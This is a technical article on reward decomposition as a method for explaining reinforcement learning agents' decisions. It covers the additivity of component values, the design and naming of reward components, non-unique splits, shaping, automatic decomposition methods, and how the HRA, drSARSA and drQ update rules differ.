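# Reward decomposition explanations for reinforcement learning agents

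## What a reward decomposition explanation is

Reward decomposition is a method for explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. If an agent driving a car in a racing game swerves, it may have done so to get closer to the goal, which raises its reward, or to avoid an obstacle and the penalty for crashing, as Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). An ordinary agent gives each action a single score and takes the action with the highest one. If swerving scores 5.0 and holding straight scores 4.8, an observer can tell that the agent prefers to swerve, and by how much, but not why, because each score combines the ground gained with the risk of a crash. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate forecast for each kind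 of reward, such as progress or crashes, so the observer can see how it traded one kind against another when it swerved.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent observes a *state*, which for the racing car might be its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It chooses an *action*, such as steering left, and receives a *reward*, a number that the designer's formula computes from the state and the action. The environment then moves to a new state, usually partly by chance. The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent's *policy*, written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

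Immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action is good. A swerve, for example, burns fuel now, but its benefit comes a few seconds later. The agent therefore tries to maximise the sum of all its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a crash penalty of 10 points counts as 10 if the crash happens immediately, 9 if it happens one step later and about 3.5 if it happens after ten steps.

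The score in the opening example is a *Q-value*. Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on:

```
Q^π(s,a) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ],   where s₀ = s and a₀ = a
```

E is the average over all random outcomes. The first action need not be the one π would pick, so we can compare the Q-values of swerving and holding straight in the same state, with π choosing every later action in both cases. An agent that acts on its Q-values takes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest value. Realistic tasks have far too many states to list, so a neural network estimates the values.

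### Why the parts add up

Many reward functions are sums of different types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of the video game Dota 2, where the reward for one well-known agent combined more than ten types, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists. Ordinary training adds the types together before the agent receives the reward, so the breakdown is lost. Reward decomposition instead gives the agent a vector at every step, with one entry R_c(s,a) for each *reward component* c. The entries sum to the original reward, R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a), and the agent's goal is still to maximize the total.

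Each component now has a Q-value of its own, the *component value* Q_c^π(s,a), which has the same definition as before except that it counts rewards of type c only. The component values sum to the ordinary Q-value, here called the *composite value*, and the proof takes four lines:

```
Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t) ]
         = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_c R_c(s_t,a_t) ]
         = Σ_c E[ Σ_t γ^t R_c(s_t,a_t) ]
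         = Σ_c Q_c^π(s,a)
```

The second line replaces the reward with the sum of its parts. The third uses the linearity of expectation. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the quantities depend on one another, as progress and crashing do. The last line applies the definition of a component value.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a slightly more general version in which each component carries a weight w_c, so that the composite value is Σ_c w_c Q_c^π(s,a). They also note that although the components must be combined as a sum, each one can be as complicated a function of the state as the designer likes. The policy does not have to be good either. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, go through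 the same steps for an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random.

Here is the swerve again with invented numbers for three components.

| | Progress | Fuel | Crash | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 7.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| Hold straight | 9.5 | −0.7 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Difference | −2.5 | −0.8 | +3.5 | +0.2 |

The agent looks nearly indifferent if we consider only the composite values. The components show that swerving gives up a lot of progress and uses some extra fuel, but greatly reduces the expected crash penalty. A second car could have the same composite values for the opposite reason. Suppose its component values are 9.0, −2.0 and −2.0 for swerving, and 6.9, −1.1 and −1.0 for holding straight. The totals are again 5.0 and 4.8, but this car swerves to make more progress and accepts more danger to do it. The bottom row of the table is called a reward difference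 explanation (RDX). When there are many components, a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens the row to the entries that are enough to explain the choice.

The derivation requires every term to use the same fixed policy π. Suppose the road ahead forks. The left branch brings 10 in progress and −8 in crashes, a total of 2, and the right branch brings 3 in progress and no crashes, a total of 3. A policy that maximises the total goes right, and its component values at the fork are 3 and 0. Now suppose each component is forecast as if it alone decided the turn. The progress forecast is 10, based on a left turn, and the crash forecast is 0, based on a right turn. Each forecast is correct for some policy, but no car can collect their sum of 10, because no car can take both branches. Van Seijen and colleagues deliberately train forecasts of roughly this kind to make learning easier, and they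 state that the sum differs from the true optimal value. This may be acceptable for a program that only has to play well, but it is a serious defect in an explanation, because the components don't describe the future under any single policy.

The fixed policy also limits what anyone can conclude from the weights. If the designer halves the weight on crashes, the first car's composite values become 5.25 for swerving and 6.8 for holding straight, so the greedy action flips. These values correctly evaluate the old policy under the new priorities but, as MacGlashan and colleagues warn, they don't predict how well an agent retrained with those priorities would do, since it would also drive differently after the first move.

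The proof applies to true values, but a trained agent has only estimates, and it usually calculates the composite value by adding up its estimates for the components. The columns of such a table therefore always sum correctly, even when every entry is wrong, so a correct sum is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

### How a training device became an explanation

Reward decomposition predates its use for explanation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a complex agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the largest total. The system reached the best overall policy when the subagents learned with Sarsa, which estimates the value of the policy actually in use. It reached a worse policy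 with Q-learning, because each subagent then estimated values as if it alone would choose all later actions. A subagent could also sometimes use a much smaller description of the world than the full agent needed.

Van Seijen and colleagues took up this last point fourteen years later. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, a forecast for one pellet depends mostly on the positions of the player and the pellet, while the value of the whole game depends on everything on the screen. They gave each object its own reward and built the forecasts from nearly 1,800 small value functions. They estimated that this replaced one problem with about 10^77 states with many problems of about 10^3 states each. The agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. They used separate values because these were easy to learn, and did not intend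 them for people to read.

The use of reward decomposition for explanation came from research on programming. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) worked on programs in which the programmer leaves some choices open and reinforcement learning fills them in. A programmer who leaves a decision to the agent will want to know why it made that choice, but a Q-value, they wrote, "compresses the knowledge about the problem into a single value". They therefore had the programmer attach a label wherever the program gives out reward. In their test problem, an agent gathers fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, and the labels distinguish nine types of reward, one for each fruit location and one for lightning. The agent forecasts each type separately, so the programmer can see which fruit a move to the right is for and how much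 risk of lightning it carries. They trained the agent with Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa scheme, using reward types in place of subagents.

Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the idea to reinforcement learning agents in general. They also noticed that explaining an agent's choices sets a stricter standard than speeding up its learning, which only requires that the agent end up acting well. An explanation compares the chosen action with the rejected ones, so each separate forecast must be right for both under the policy the agent follows. The researchers found that existing training methods did not meet this standard and proposed another, decomposed-reward Q-learning (drQ).

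### What kind of explanation it is

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers, published up to 2024, by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Reward decomposition explains single actions, and the survey places it among the methods that justify an action by its expected outcome. Saulières finds only ten works that explain an action through reward, and eight of them use decomposition. Six of those eight combine it with something else, such as a summary of the agent's general behaviour, a map of the important parts of the screen or a picture of what would have followed from another action. This suggests that researchers have found the component values useful but rarely sufficient.

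The method has since spread to applied fields. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists it first among the techniques for explaining reinforcement learning in radio systems. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the code of a controller's reward function to return the separate components, each with a short name. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) values the actions of football players by forecasting several tactical rewards and weighting them. The fixed policy there is the behaviour of the players in the recorded data, not that of a trained agent, so the model forecasts what tends to follow when people play as those players did.

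Surveys usually separate *intrinsic* explanations, where the model is simple enough to read directly, from *post-hoc* explanations, which are produced after the model is trained. Reward decomposition fits neither label well. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes, the designer splits the reward before learning starts. The agent then learns a value for each component during training, so in that sense the explanation is built in. But the policy is still a neural network, which people can't read the way they can read a short list of rules. The advantage over many post-hoc methods is that reward decomposition doesn't use a second, simpler model to approximate the agent. In the usual design, the explanation shows the same component values that the agent adds up to choose an action. An agent that has learned only a single Q-value for each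 action has no component values to show, so someone would have to train them first.

The explanation is also *local*, meaning that it concerns one decision in one state. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes requests to explain an action, a trajectory or an entire policy, and adds a fourth, to explain a behaviour, defined as a pattern of actions across many episodes. A table of component values explains a single action. It can show why the car swerved at one bend, but explaining why it swerves at so many bends requires many such tables and a way to summarise them.

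Finally, the explanation describes decisions in terms of expected reward. The −4.0 in the crash column is a forecast of discounted penalties. It does not show what led the network to that figure, which could be the wet road, the car ahead, or some quirk of the training data. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) addresses that question with a separate tool, a saliency map for each component, which marks the parts of the input that mattered most to that component's value.

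## Choosing the reward components

The designer chooses the columns of a component table. The racing car's table had columns for progress, fuel and crashes because its designer divided the reward that way before training began. If the reward had been divided differently, the same swerve would have been explained in other terms. Designers usually start from the program that computes the reward.

### From reward code to named parts

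Reward code often adds up separate terms, one for each thing the designer wants to encourage or discourage, and the simplest decomposition makes each term a component. Juozapaitis and colleagues did this for Lunar Lander, a simulator in which an agent fires three engines to land a rocket on a pad. The standard code already distinguished a penalty of 100 for crashing, a bonus of 100 for landing safely, the fuel cost of the main engine, the fuel cost of the side engines, and a *shaping reward*, extra reward that guides learning but isn't the goal of the task. They changed the simulator slightly to report these separately, then divided the shaping reward into four parts, for the rocket's angle, its legs' contact with the ground, its distance from the pad and its speed.

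Reward components can represent events, such as crashing and landing, or properties of an object, such as its angle and speed. A designer can also give each object its own component, as van Seijen and colleagues did in Ms. Pac-Man, or use one component for each type of object. Cliffworld, a small grid world that Juozapaitis and colleagues also used, has components for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure.

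Components based on events suit rewards that arrive at distinct moments, and their columns are easy to put into words, as in "swerving makes a crash less likely." Object components show where the reward will come from, but there can be too many of them to read in a chart. Ms. Pac-Man, for example, has over 150 objects. Property components suit penalties that build up at every step, such as the distance of a water level from its target, but they are easy to misread. The angle column in Lunar Lander includes only the designer's penalty for tilting. If tilting makes a crash more likely, that loss appears in the crash column, so a small number in the angle column does not mean that the angle hardly matters.

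*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) splits the scores of six Atari games into components without changing the totals. In Gopher, the player earns 80 points for killing a gopher and 20 for filling a hole. In UpNDown, an enemy car brings 400 points, a flag 100 and staying alive 10. When each amount corresponds to only one event, a designer can identify the event from the change in score alone.

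Components based on amounts are not always meaningful to people, though. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) divide rewards by sign and size because this can make learning easier. In one of their schemes, a reward of 50 becomes 1 point in a band for amounts up to 1, 9 points in a band from 1 to 10, and 40 points in a band from 10 to 100. When all the forecasts follow the same policy, each band's value is the expected return from that band's rewards, and Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to it when the agent stores its values in a table. Fatemi and Tavakoli therefore go too far when they state that the value learned for one band has no meaning by itself, not even as this expected return. The problem with using these bands in explanations is that nobody has a reason to care how many points will fall between 1 and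 10.

The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the reward. Suppose the racing car's crash column covers both the car ahead and the barrier beside the track. Swerving cuts the expected penalty for hitting the car from 4.0 to 0.1, but raises the expected penalty for hitting the barrier from 0 to 0.4. A single crash column would show only the net gain of +3.5, while separate columns would show +3.9 for the car and −0.4 for the barrier, making the added danger visible. Cliffworld has a similar problem because its treasure component covers one treasure worth 1 point and another worth 15. A low treasure value could mean that the agent expects the small treasure or that it has little chance of reaching the large one. Dividing the reward more finely also has drawbacks. Each component is nonzero less often, so the agent has fewer examples to learn from, and splitting or merging columns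 changes which entries an MSX lists. A sensible rule is to separate two rewards if an action could raise one and lower the other, and if the reader would want to know.

Component names need as much care as the components themselves. In the *TalkToAgent* test system, an agent controls two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at their target levels. The reward subtracts 100 times the squared error of each level and the squared change in the pump settings since the last step. This last term appears in the explanations as "control effort". An operator could easily take that to mean energy use, but a pump that runs steadily at full power incurs no penalty under this formula. "Change in pump settings" would be less likely to mislead.

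After naming the parts, the designer should check that they sum to the original reward by running both versions of the reward code on recorded episodes and comparing them step by step. The comparison has to use rewards, because estimated values add up even when they are wrong, and it should include the last step of each episode. In the public OpenAI Gym code for Lunar Lander, the final step replaces the running total with −100 or +100, so a split that copied the code line by line would report fuel and shaping rewards that the agent did not receive on that step.

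The Ms. Pac-Man components of van Seijen and colleagues would fail this check against the game's score. The researchers first added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. They valued every bonus fruit at 200 points, although the game awards between 100 and 5,000. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost penalties outweighed them and the agent had trouble finishing levels. The researchers therefore rescaled the point-scoring values to between 0 and 1 and cut the ghost penalty to 10. These changes helped the agent play, but a chart of its component values would not be in game points.

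### One reward, endlessly many splits

A split that passes the check is still only one of infinitely many, as van Seijen and colleagues note. Take any function f(s,a), add it to one component and subtract it from another:

```
R₁′ = R₁ + f          R₂′ = R₂ − f
Q₁′ = Q₁ + F          Q₂′ = Q₂ − F

where F(s,a) = E[ f(s₀,a₀) + γ f(s₁,a₁) + γ² f(s₂,a₂) + … ],   s₀ = s and a₀ = a
```

The total reward, the composite value of every action, and the optimal policy stay the same, but the values in two columns of the table have changed in opposite directions.

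Suppose the racing car's designer adds 1 point per step to progress, on the grounds that staying in the race is a kind of progress, and subtracts 1 point per step from fuel as a fixed running cost. Let γ be 0.9, let a crash cost 10 points, and let the race end only when the car crashes. If T is the number of steps left, the extra points are worth

```
E[ 1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) ] = (1 − E[γ^T]) / (1 − γ)
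```

We can calculate E[γ^T] from the crash column of the original table. Swerving has an expected crash penalty of 0.5, which equals 10 · E[γ^(T−1)], so E[γ^T] is 0.045 and the extra points are worth 9.55. If the car holds straight, it is likely to crash sooner, so the expected penalty rises to 4.0 and the extra points are worth only 6.4.

| Swerve minus hold straight | Progress | Fuel | Crash | Composite value |
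|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | −2.5 | −0.8 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| After moving 1 point per step | +0.65 | −3.95 | +3.5 | +0.2 |

The car drives the same way under both splits, and both rows are correct. Under the original split, it gives up progress to avoid a crash, while under the new one it gains progress and avoids a crash but incurs a large fuel penalty.

Such a change shifts the difference between actions a and b in the first component by F(s,a) − F(s,b), so it does not affect the comparison if F is the same for both. In a task that never ends, a constant c per step contributes c/(1−γ) whichever action is taken, so it cancels. It also cancels if every episode has the same fixed length, but not if the actions affect how long the episode lasts, as they do in the race.

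A designer who knew the environment well enough could give the progress component any values at all, and the components would still sum to the correct total. For a fixed policy, let F(s,a) be any function that is zero once the episode is over, and let f(s,a) = F(s,a) − γE[F(s′,a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. The value of f is then F, so adding f to the progress reward and subtracting it from another component's reward shifts their values by F in opposite directions. In practice, the component's name prevents this, because an arbitrary f would look absurd as a definition of progress to a reader who can see the formula for each component.

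### Shaping rewards that cancel

One kind of reward always cancels. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The agent receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Van Seijen and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell that such a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The component value shows why. Over an episode of T steps,

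```
Q_shape(s,a) = E[ (γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γ^(T−1)(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) ]
             = E[ γ^T Φ(s_T) ] − Φ(s₀)
             = −Φ(s)
```

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. In a task that ends, the last potential is zero because the designer sets the potential of final states to zero. In a task that never ends, the factor γ^T shrinks the last term towards zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded. The shaping component is therefore worth −Φ(s) for every action, whatever the agent does later, so its entry in any RDX is zero.

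Conversely, if F(s,a) equals G(s) for every action, then f(s,a) equals G(s) − γE[G(s′)], which on average is potential-based shaping with Φ = −G. A transfer between components therefore leaves every comparison unchanged exactly when it has this form. A constant reward c in an endless task has this form, with Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state. In the race it does not, because the potential would have to drop to zero at the crash and a constant reward does not include that final correction.

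Designers can use this to test their forecasts. If the shaping is exactly potential-based, any non-zero shaping entry in an RDX is an estimation error. Shaping with a zero entry may still have helped the agent find its policy.

Lunar Lander's shaping is close to this form but differs in two ways. The Gym code scores each state by subtracting 100 times the distance to the pad, 100 times the speed and 100 times the tilt, and adding 10 for each leg on the ground. The shaping reward is the new score minus the old one, but the new score isn't multiplied by γ. On the last step, a fixed reward of ±100 replaces the shaping reward, so the potential is never returned to zero.

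As a result, the shaping component depends on when the score changes. Suppose the rocket's score will jump from −100 to 0 after 50 steps if it fires the main engine now, or after 100 steps if it doesn't. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Juozapaitis and colleagues used, the jump is worth 60.5 points if the engine fires and 36.6 if it doesn't, so the shaping component is about 24 points higher for firing. Exact shaping would have added 1 point for every step of waiting, making the two values equal. Shaping can therefore dominate decisions in this simulator, as Juozapaitis and colleagues found.

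### What a sum of parts leaves out

Some rewards can't be split into a separate component for each consideration. For example, a car might earn 1 point only when it is both fast and in its lane. Since either condition alone earns 0, separate components for speed and lane-keeping would add up to 0 even when both conditions hold. The designer can use a single component called "fast and in lane", but a fall in its value doesn't show which condition is at risk. Thresholds cause the same difficulty. If an agent earns a bonus for finishing within a minute, many small time savings may contribute to it, and a single bonus component doesn't divide the credit among them.

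Even when the reward is a sum, the component values are averages, so they do not show whether two rewards come together. Zhang and colleagues built one maze in which a randomly moving agent can reach either of two rewards but never both, and another in which it gets both or neither. If each reward is worth 1 point and is reached half the time, the component values are the same in both mazes, apart from discounting. The difference would matter to someone who needs both outcomes together, such as a delivered parcel and enough charge for the robot to return. Zhang and colleagues' method learns the joint distribution of the rewards, and after 1.25 million frames of training, its samples closely matched the true distribution in both mazes.

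A reward that only marks success or failure can hardly be decomposed. If an agent receives 1 point for winning a game of chess and nothing otherwise, the reward has a single component, whose value equals the composite value. Zhang and colleagues divide the score of the game Pong into points won and points lost, and such a reward can't be divided much further. Sometimes a designer can divide failures by cause, such as running out of fuel or hitting the ground. The explanation then shows what kind of failure the agent expects, but not what makes success likely.

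A table of component values also has no column for anything the designer never rewarded. If the reward ignores passenger comfort, the table cannot show that swerving will throw the passengers about. The designer could add a comfort component with a weight of zero and train a forecast for it. Horde, an earlier system that van Seijen and colleagues built on, learned many forecasts for signals that need not be part of the agent's reward. People could use a comfort forecast to anticipate a rough ride, but comfort would not be a reason for the agent's choice because it would not affect the composite value.

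### Letting a program find the parts

Several researchers have tried to find components automatically when only the total reward is available. They need some criterion for a good split, because a useless one is always at hand, such as giving each of n components 1/n of the reward. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, look for components that an agent can collect one at a time. Let U_i^j be the expected discounted amount of component i that an agent collects when it pursues only component j. In its basic form, their method maximises

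```
Σ_i U_i^i  −  Σ_{i≠j} U_i^j
```

The first sum is large when each component is worth pursuing, and the second is small when pursuing one component does not also earn reward from the others. A neural network assigns each component a share of the reward in every state. A separate policy learns to pursue each component, and the shares change as the policies improve.

Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5×5 grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, it divided the grid into halves. With three, it kept the top half together and separated the two bottom corners, and with four, it gave each corner its own component. Some early runs put all four rewards into a single component, so the researchers gave extra weight to whichever component was closest to becoming empty.

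They then used the method on three Atari games and plotted the position of the player, or in one game the player's laser, whenever a component produced a reward. Almost every reward went entirely to one component, and the components mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. But few people would give "reward from the left side" as a reason for a move in Seaquest, a game about shooting sharks and rescuing divers. Splitting the reward into shares also causes a problem when rewards can be negative. If a gain of 2 and a loss of 2 fall on the same step, the total is 0 and there is nothing to split.

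The method also needs an environment that can restart from chosen states. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent builds its forecast of the total return from two or three partial forecasts, and an extra training term pushes these to favour different actions. In Seaquest, one partial forecast was higher when the submarine surfaced with divers and refilled its oxygen, and the other was higher when it shot sharks. When the researchers had the agent choose every action using only the shark forecast, the submarine attacked aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen. A player would recognise these two concerns, but the method learns forecasts of return rather than rewards, and the researchers describe the individual rewards behind them as arbitrary.

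*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bases the split on information instead of behaviour. Under its objective, the components must sum to the observed reward, and each should depend on as little of the state as possible but on something that the others do not. In a test grid world, the agent gains 2 points for finding treasure and loses 2 for colliding with a monster. From the total reward alone, the method learned one component that depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and another that depends on the positions of the agent and the monster. On a step where the agent found the treasure and hit the monster at once, the total reward was 0 and the method predicted components of 1.92 and −1.84.

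This objective excludes some artificial splits, such as adding a function of the agent's position to the whole reward and subtracting it from an otherwise empty component. It does not remove the ambiguity, however, because both of the correct components already depend on the agent's position. Moving a function of that position from one to the other leaves each with the same inputs, so the objective cannot distinguish the two splits, even though their component values may differ. The good result in the grid world must therefore depend partly on how the network happened to train.

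The Atari results of Lin and colleagues are less exact. In Gopher, where their agent receives 0.8 for catching a gopher, the method assigned about 0.6 to the gopher component and 0.2 to the hole-filling component. An explanation based on this split would attribute roughly a quarter of the reward for every gopher to filling holes. The method also doesn't name the components, and their order is arbitrary. The paper's discussion of UpNDown links the first component to jumping on cars in one passage and to flags in another.

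In the published NeurIPS reviews of *RD²* (2020), one referee called the method "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how actions change the environment. Another asked what would happen if there were more components than sources of reward, a question that a designer who doesn't know the sources would face immediately.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use similar criteria to find which parts of the state each reward component depends on. They train their agents with known components and leave learning the decomposition and the policy together to future work. They warn of a vicious circle in which poorly chosen state features limit the policy and a poor policy collects data with little useful information.

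A language model can supply the names that these methods lack. In *TalkToAgent*, GPT-4.1 names the components as it rewrites the reward code, guided by a description of the system. If the new code fails to run, the program prompts the model for advice on fixing it. The program then simulates what the trained agent will do and plots each reward component over time, so it can explain an agent that never learned component values. For one moment in the tank task, the plot showed that the agent would first correct the level of the second tank and then balance both. An engineer would understand these components because they come from a formula an engineer wrote. Neither Grimm and Singh nor Lin and colleagues tested whether people could understand the components, and *TalkToAgent* relies on its researchers' own reading of the examples.

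The tank task is also an easy test of splitting a reward, because its reward was already a sum of three terms. *TalkToAgent* reports about 97 per cent accuracy in choosing the right explanation tool for a question, and separately tests code for alternative policies, but it reports no check that the parts sum to the original reward. If the rewritten function left out the factor of 100 on one of the water levels, it would still run without an error and produce a plausible chart. Comparing the outputs of the old and new functions on a few recorded steps would reveal the mistake.

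## Training a value estimate for each component

When the reward is split into named components, the agent has to learn a forecast for each one from experience. It could wait until an episode ends and add up the rewards from each component, but most algorithms learn after every step by *bootstrapping*, which means using one estimate to correct another. After the racing car swerves, the algorithm moves its crash forecast for swerving a little towards the crash penalty just received plus the discounted crash forecast for the next state. The next state has a separate forecast for each action, so the algorithm must choose which action's forecast to use. HRA, drSARSA and drQ choose this action differently, and the choice determines which policy the component values describe.

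### Three update rules

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward vector with entry r_c for component c, and arrives in state s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues write all three methods as one algorithm that differs only in the next action a′:

```
Q_c(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) ]     for every component c

HRA       a′ = the action b with the highest Q_c(s′,b), a separate choice for each c
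drSARSA   a′ = the action the exploring agent actually takes in s′
drQ       a′ = the action b with the highest Σ_k Q_k(s′,b), the same for every c
```

The expression in square brackets is the *target*. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. If the episode ends at s′, the target is just r_c.

In HRA, the value estimates for different components can therefore assume different next actions. The other two rules use a single next action, a′, for all components. In drSARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is exploratory. Agents commonly explore with an *ε-greedy* rule, taking a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, so drSARSA learns the values of a policy that sometimes acts at random. In drQ, a′ is always the greedy action, so the agent can learn the values of the greedy policy while it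 explores.

Adding the targets over all components shows what each rule does to the composite value. Let r be the total reward:

```
drQ    Σ_c target = r + γ max_b Σ_c Q_c(s′,b)
HRA    Σ_c target = r + γ Σ_c max_b Q_c(s′,b)   ≥   r + γ max_b Σ_c Q_c(s′,b)
```

The drQ line is the target of ordinary Q-learning, so an agent that keeps its values in a table learns the same composite values, and makes the same choices, whether or not its designer divides the reward. This holds only if all components share one discount factor and one learning rate, a condition that Fatemi and Tavakoli also state for their algorithm. HRA takes the maximum before adding instead of after, so its total is too high whenever the components favour different actions in the next state.

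### Gold, treasure and wait

A task with a single state shows the difference. The agent has three actions. Taking the gold gives a reward of 4, and taking the treasure gives a reward of 5. Both end the episode. Waiting gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the best policy is to take the treasure at once.

All three rules learn the same values for the actions that end the episode, but not for waiting. Taking the gold has a value of 4 in gold and 0 in treasure, and taking the treasure has a value of 0 in gold and 5 in treasure.

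With HRA, the gold component's best next action is to take the gold, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in gold. The treasure component's best next action is to take the treasure, so waiting is also worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in treasure. The total value of waiting is 8.1, which is more than the 5 for taking the treasure now, so the agent waits. Waiting leaves it in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting forever.

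With drQ, both components use the greedy action of the summed values, which is to take the treasure. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 in gold and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in treasure. The total of 4.5 is less than the 5 from taking the treasure immediately, so the agent takes it.

For drSARSA, let ε be 0.3, spread evenly over the three actions. The agent takes the treasure with probability 0.8 and each of the other actions with probability 0.1. If x is the value of waiting in gold and y its value in treasure, then

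```
x = 0.9 (0.1·4 + 0.8·0 + 0.1·x),   so x = 0.36 / 0.91 ≈ 0.40
y = 0.9 (0.1·0 + 0.8·5 + 0.1·y),   so y = 3.60 / 0.91 ≈ 3.96
```

| Value of waiting | Gold | Treasure | Composite value | What the greedy agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.1 | waits for ever |
| drSARSA | 0.40 | 3.96 | 4.35 | takes the treasure |
| drQ | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | takes the treasure |

The agents trained with drSARSA and drQ behave identically when they act greedily, but their values lead to different explanations for why they don't wait. According to the drQ values, waiting would lose half a point of treasure through discounting and make no difference to gold. According to the drSARSA values, not waiting gains 1.04 in treasure and loses 0.40 in gold. The drSARSA values include this gold because the agent sometimes picks it up at random while exploring, but the greedy agent would never collect it.

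Either set of values can be right, depending on the policy being explained. If the deployed policy still explored at the same rate, the drSARSA values would be the right ones to show. Designers usually switch exploration off, though, and then those values describe a policy that the agent no longer follows. Lowering ε during training reduces the error. At ε = 0.03, the gold value of waiting falls to about 0.04, but the agent then tries waiting only once in a hundred steps and learns its value slowly. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore reject this approach, since an explanation needs accurate values for the actions that the agent does not choose.

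The HRA failure has been known for longer. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) analysed a task of the same form and called a state where the agent gets stuck in this way an *attractor*. With two rewards r₁ and r₂, the agent waits whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is greater than both of them. For rewards of 4 and 5, that means any discount factor above 5/9. The paper compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot decide between equally good food and drink. The cause is different here, because one of the agent's options is plainly better, and adding randomness to its choices doesn't help.

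An attractor can also occur without a "wait" action. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent standing against a wall with three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. Under HRA's rule, bumping into the wall has a value of 3γ² and a step towards a fruit has a value of γ + 2γ³, so the agent bumps into the wall forever if γ is between 0.5 and 1. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an HRA agent next to the treasure in Cliffworld.

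A low discount factor prevents this behaviour but does not correct the explanation. With γ = 0.5, HRA assigns waiting a value of 2 for gold and 2.5 for treasure. The total is 4.5, so the agent correctly takes the treasure immediately. But the gold value should be 0, because the agent would still choose the treasure over the gold after waiting. A designer who checked only the agent's behaviour would not notice this error.

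### Why drQ converges

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that under drQ every estimate Q_c(s,a) converges, with probability one, to the component value of the optimal policy. The conditions are the usual ones for Q-learning. The task has finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps a separate table entry for each combination of state, action and component. The agent must keep exploring so that it updates every state-action pair infinitely often. For each pair, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum allows the estimates to recover from bad starting values, and the finite sum of squares allows the noise to average out.

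The composite values follow ordinary Q-learning, so they need no new convergence proof. Convergence is harder to prove for the components. Proofs for Q-learning rely on the update being a *contraction* on average, meaning that applying it to two different tables of estimates shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore bring every table to the same fixed point, which contains the correct values.

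The component updates of drQ don't have this property. Imagine two tables for the gold and treasure task that differ in one entry. Table A puts the payoff of taking the gold at 5.01, table B puts it at 4.99, and both put the treasure at 5.00. The greedy action is gold in table A and treasure in table B. One full update of the values for waiting gives:

| | Greedy action | Waiting: gold | Waiting: treasure | Waiting: composite value |
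|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | gold | 4.509 | 0 | 4.509 |
| Table B | treasure | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A gap of 0.02 between the tables has grown to 4.5 in each component, while the composite values differ by only 0.009. A tiny change in the estimates can switch the greedy action, which barely changes the total but completely changes its components.

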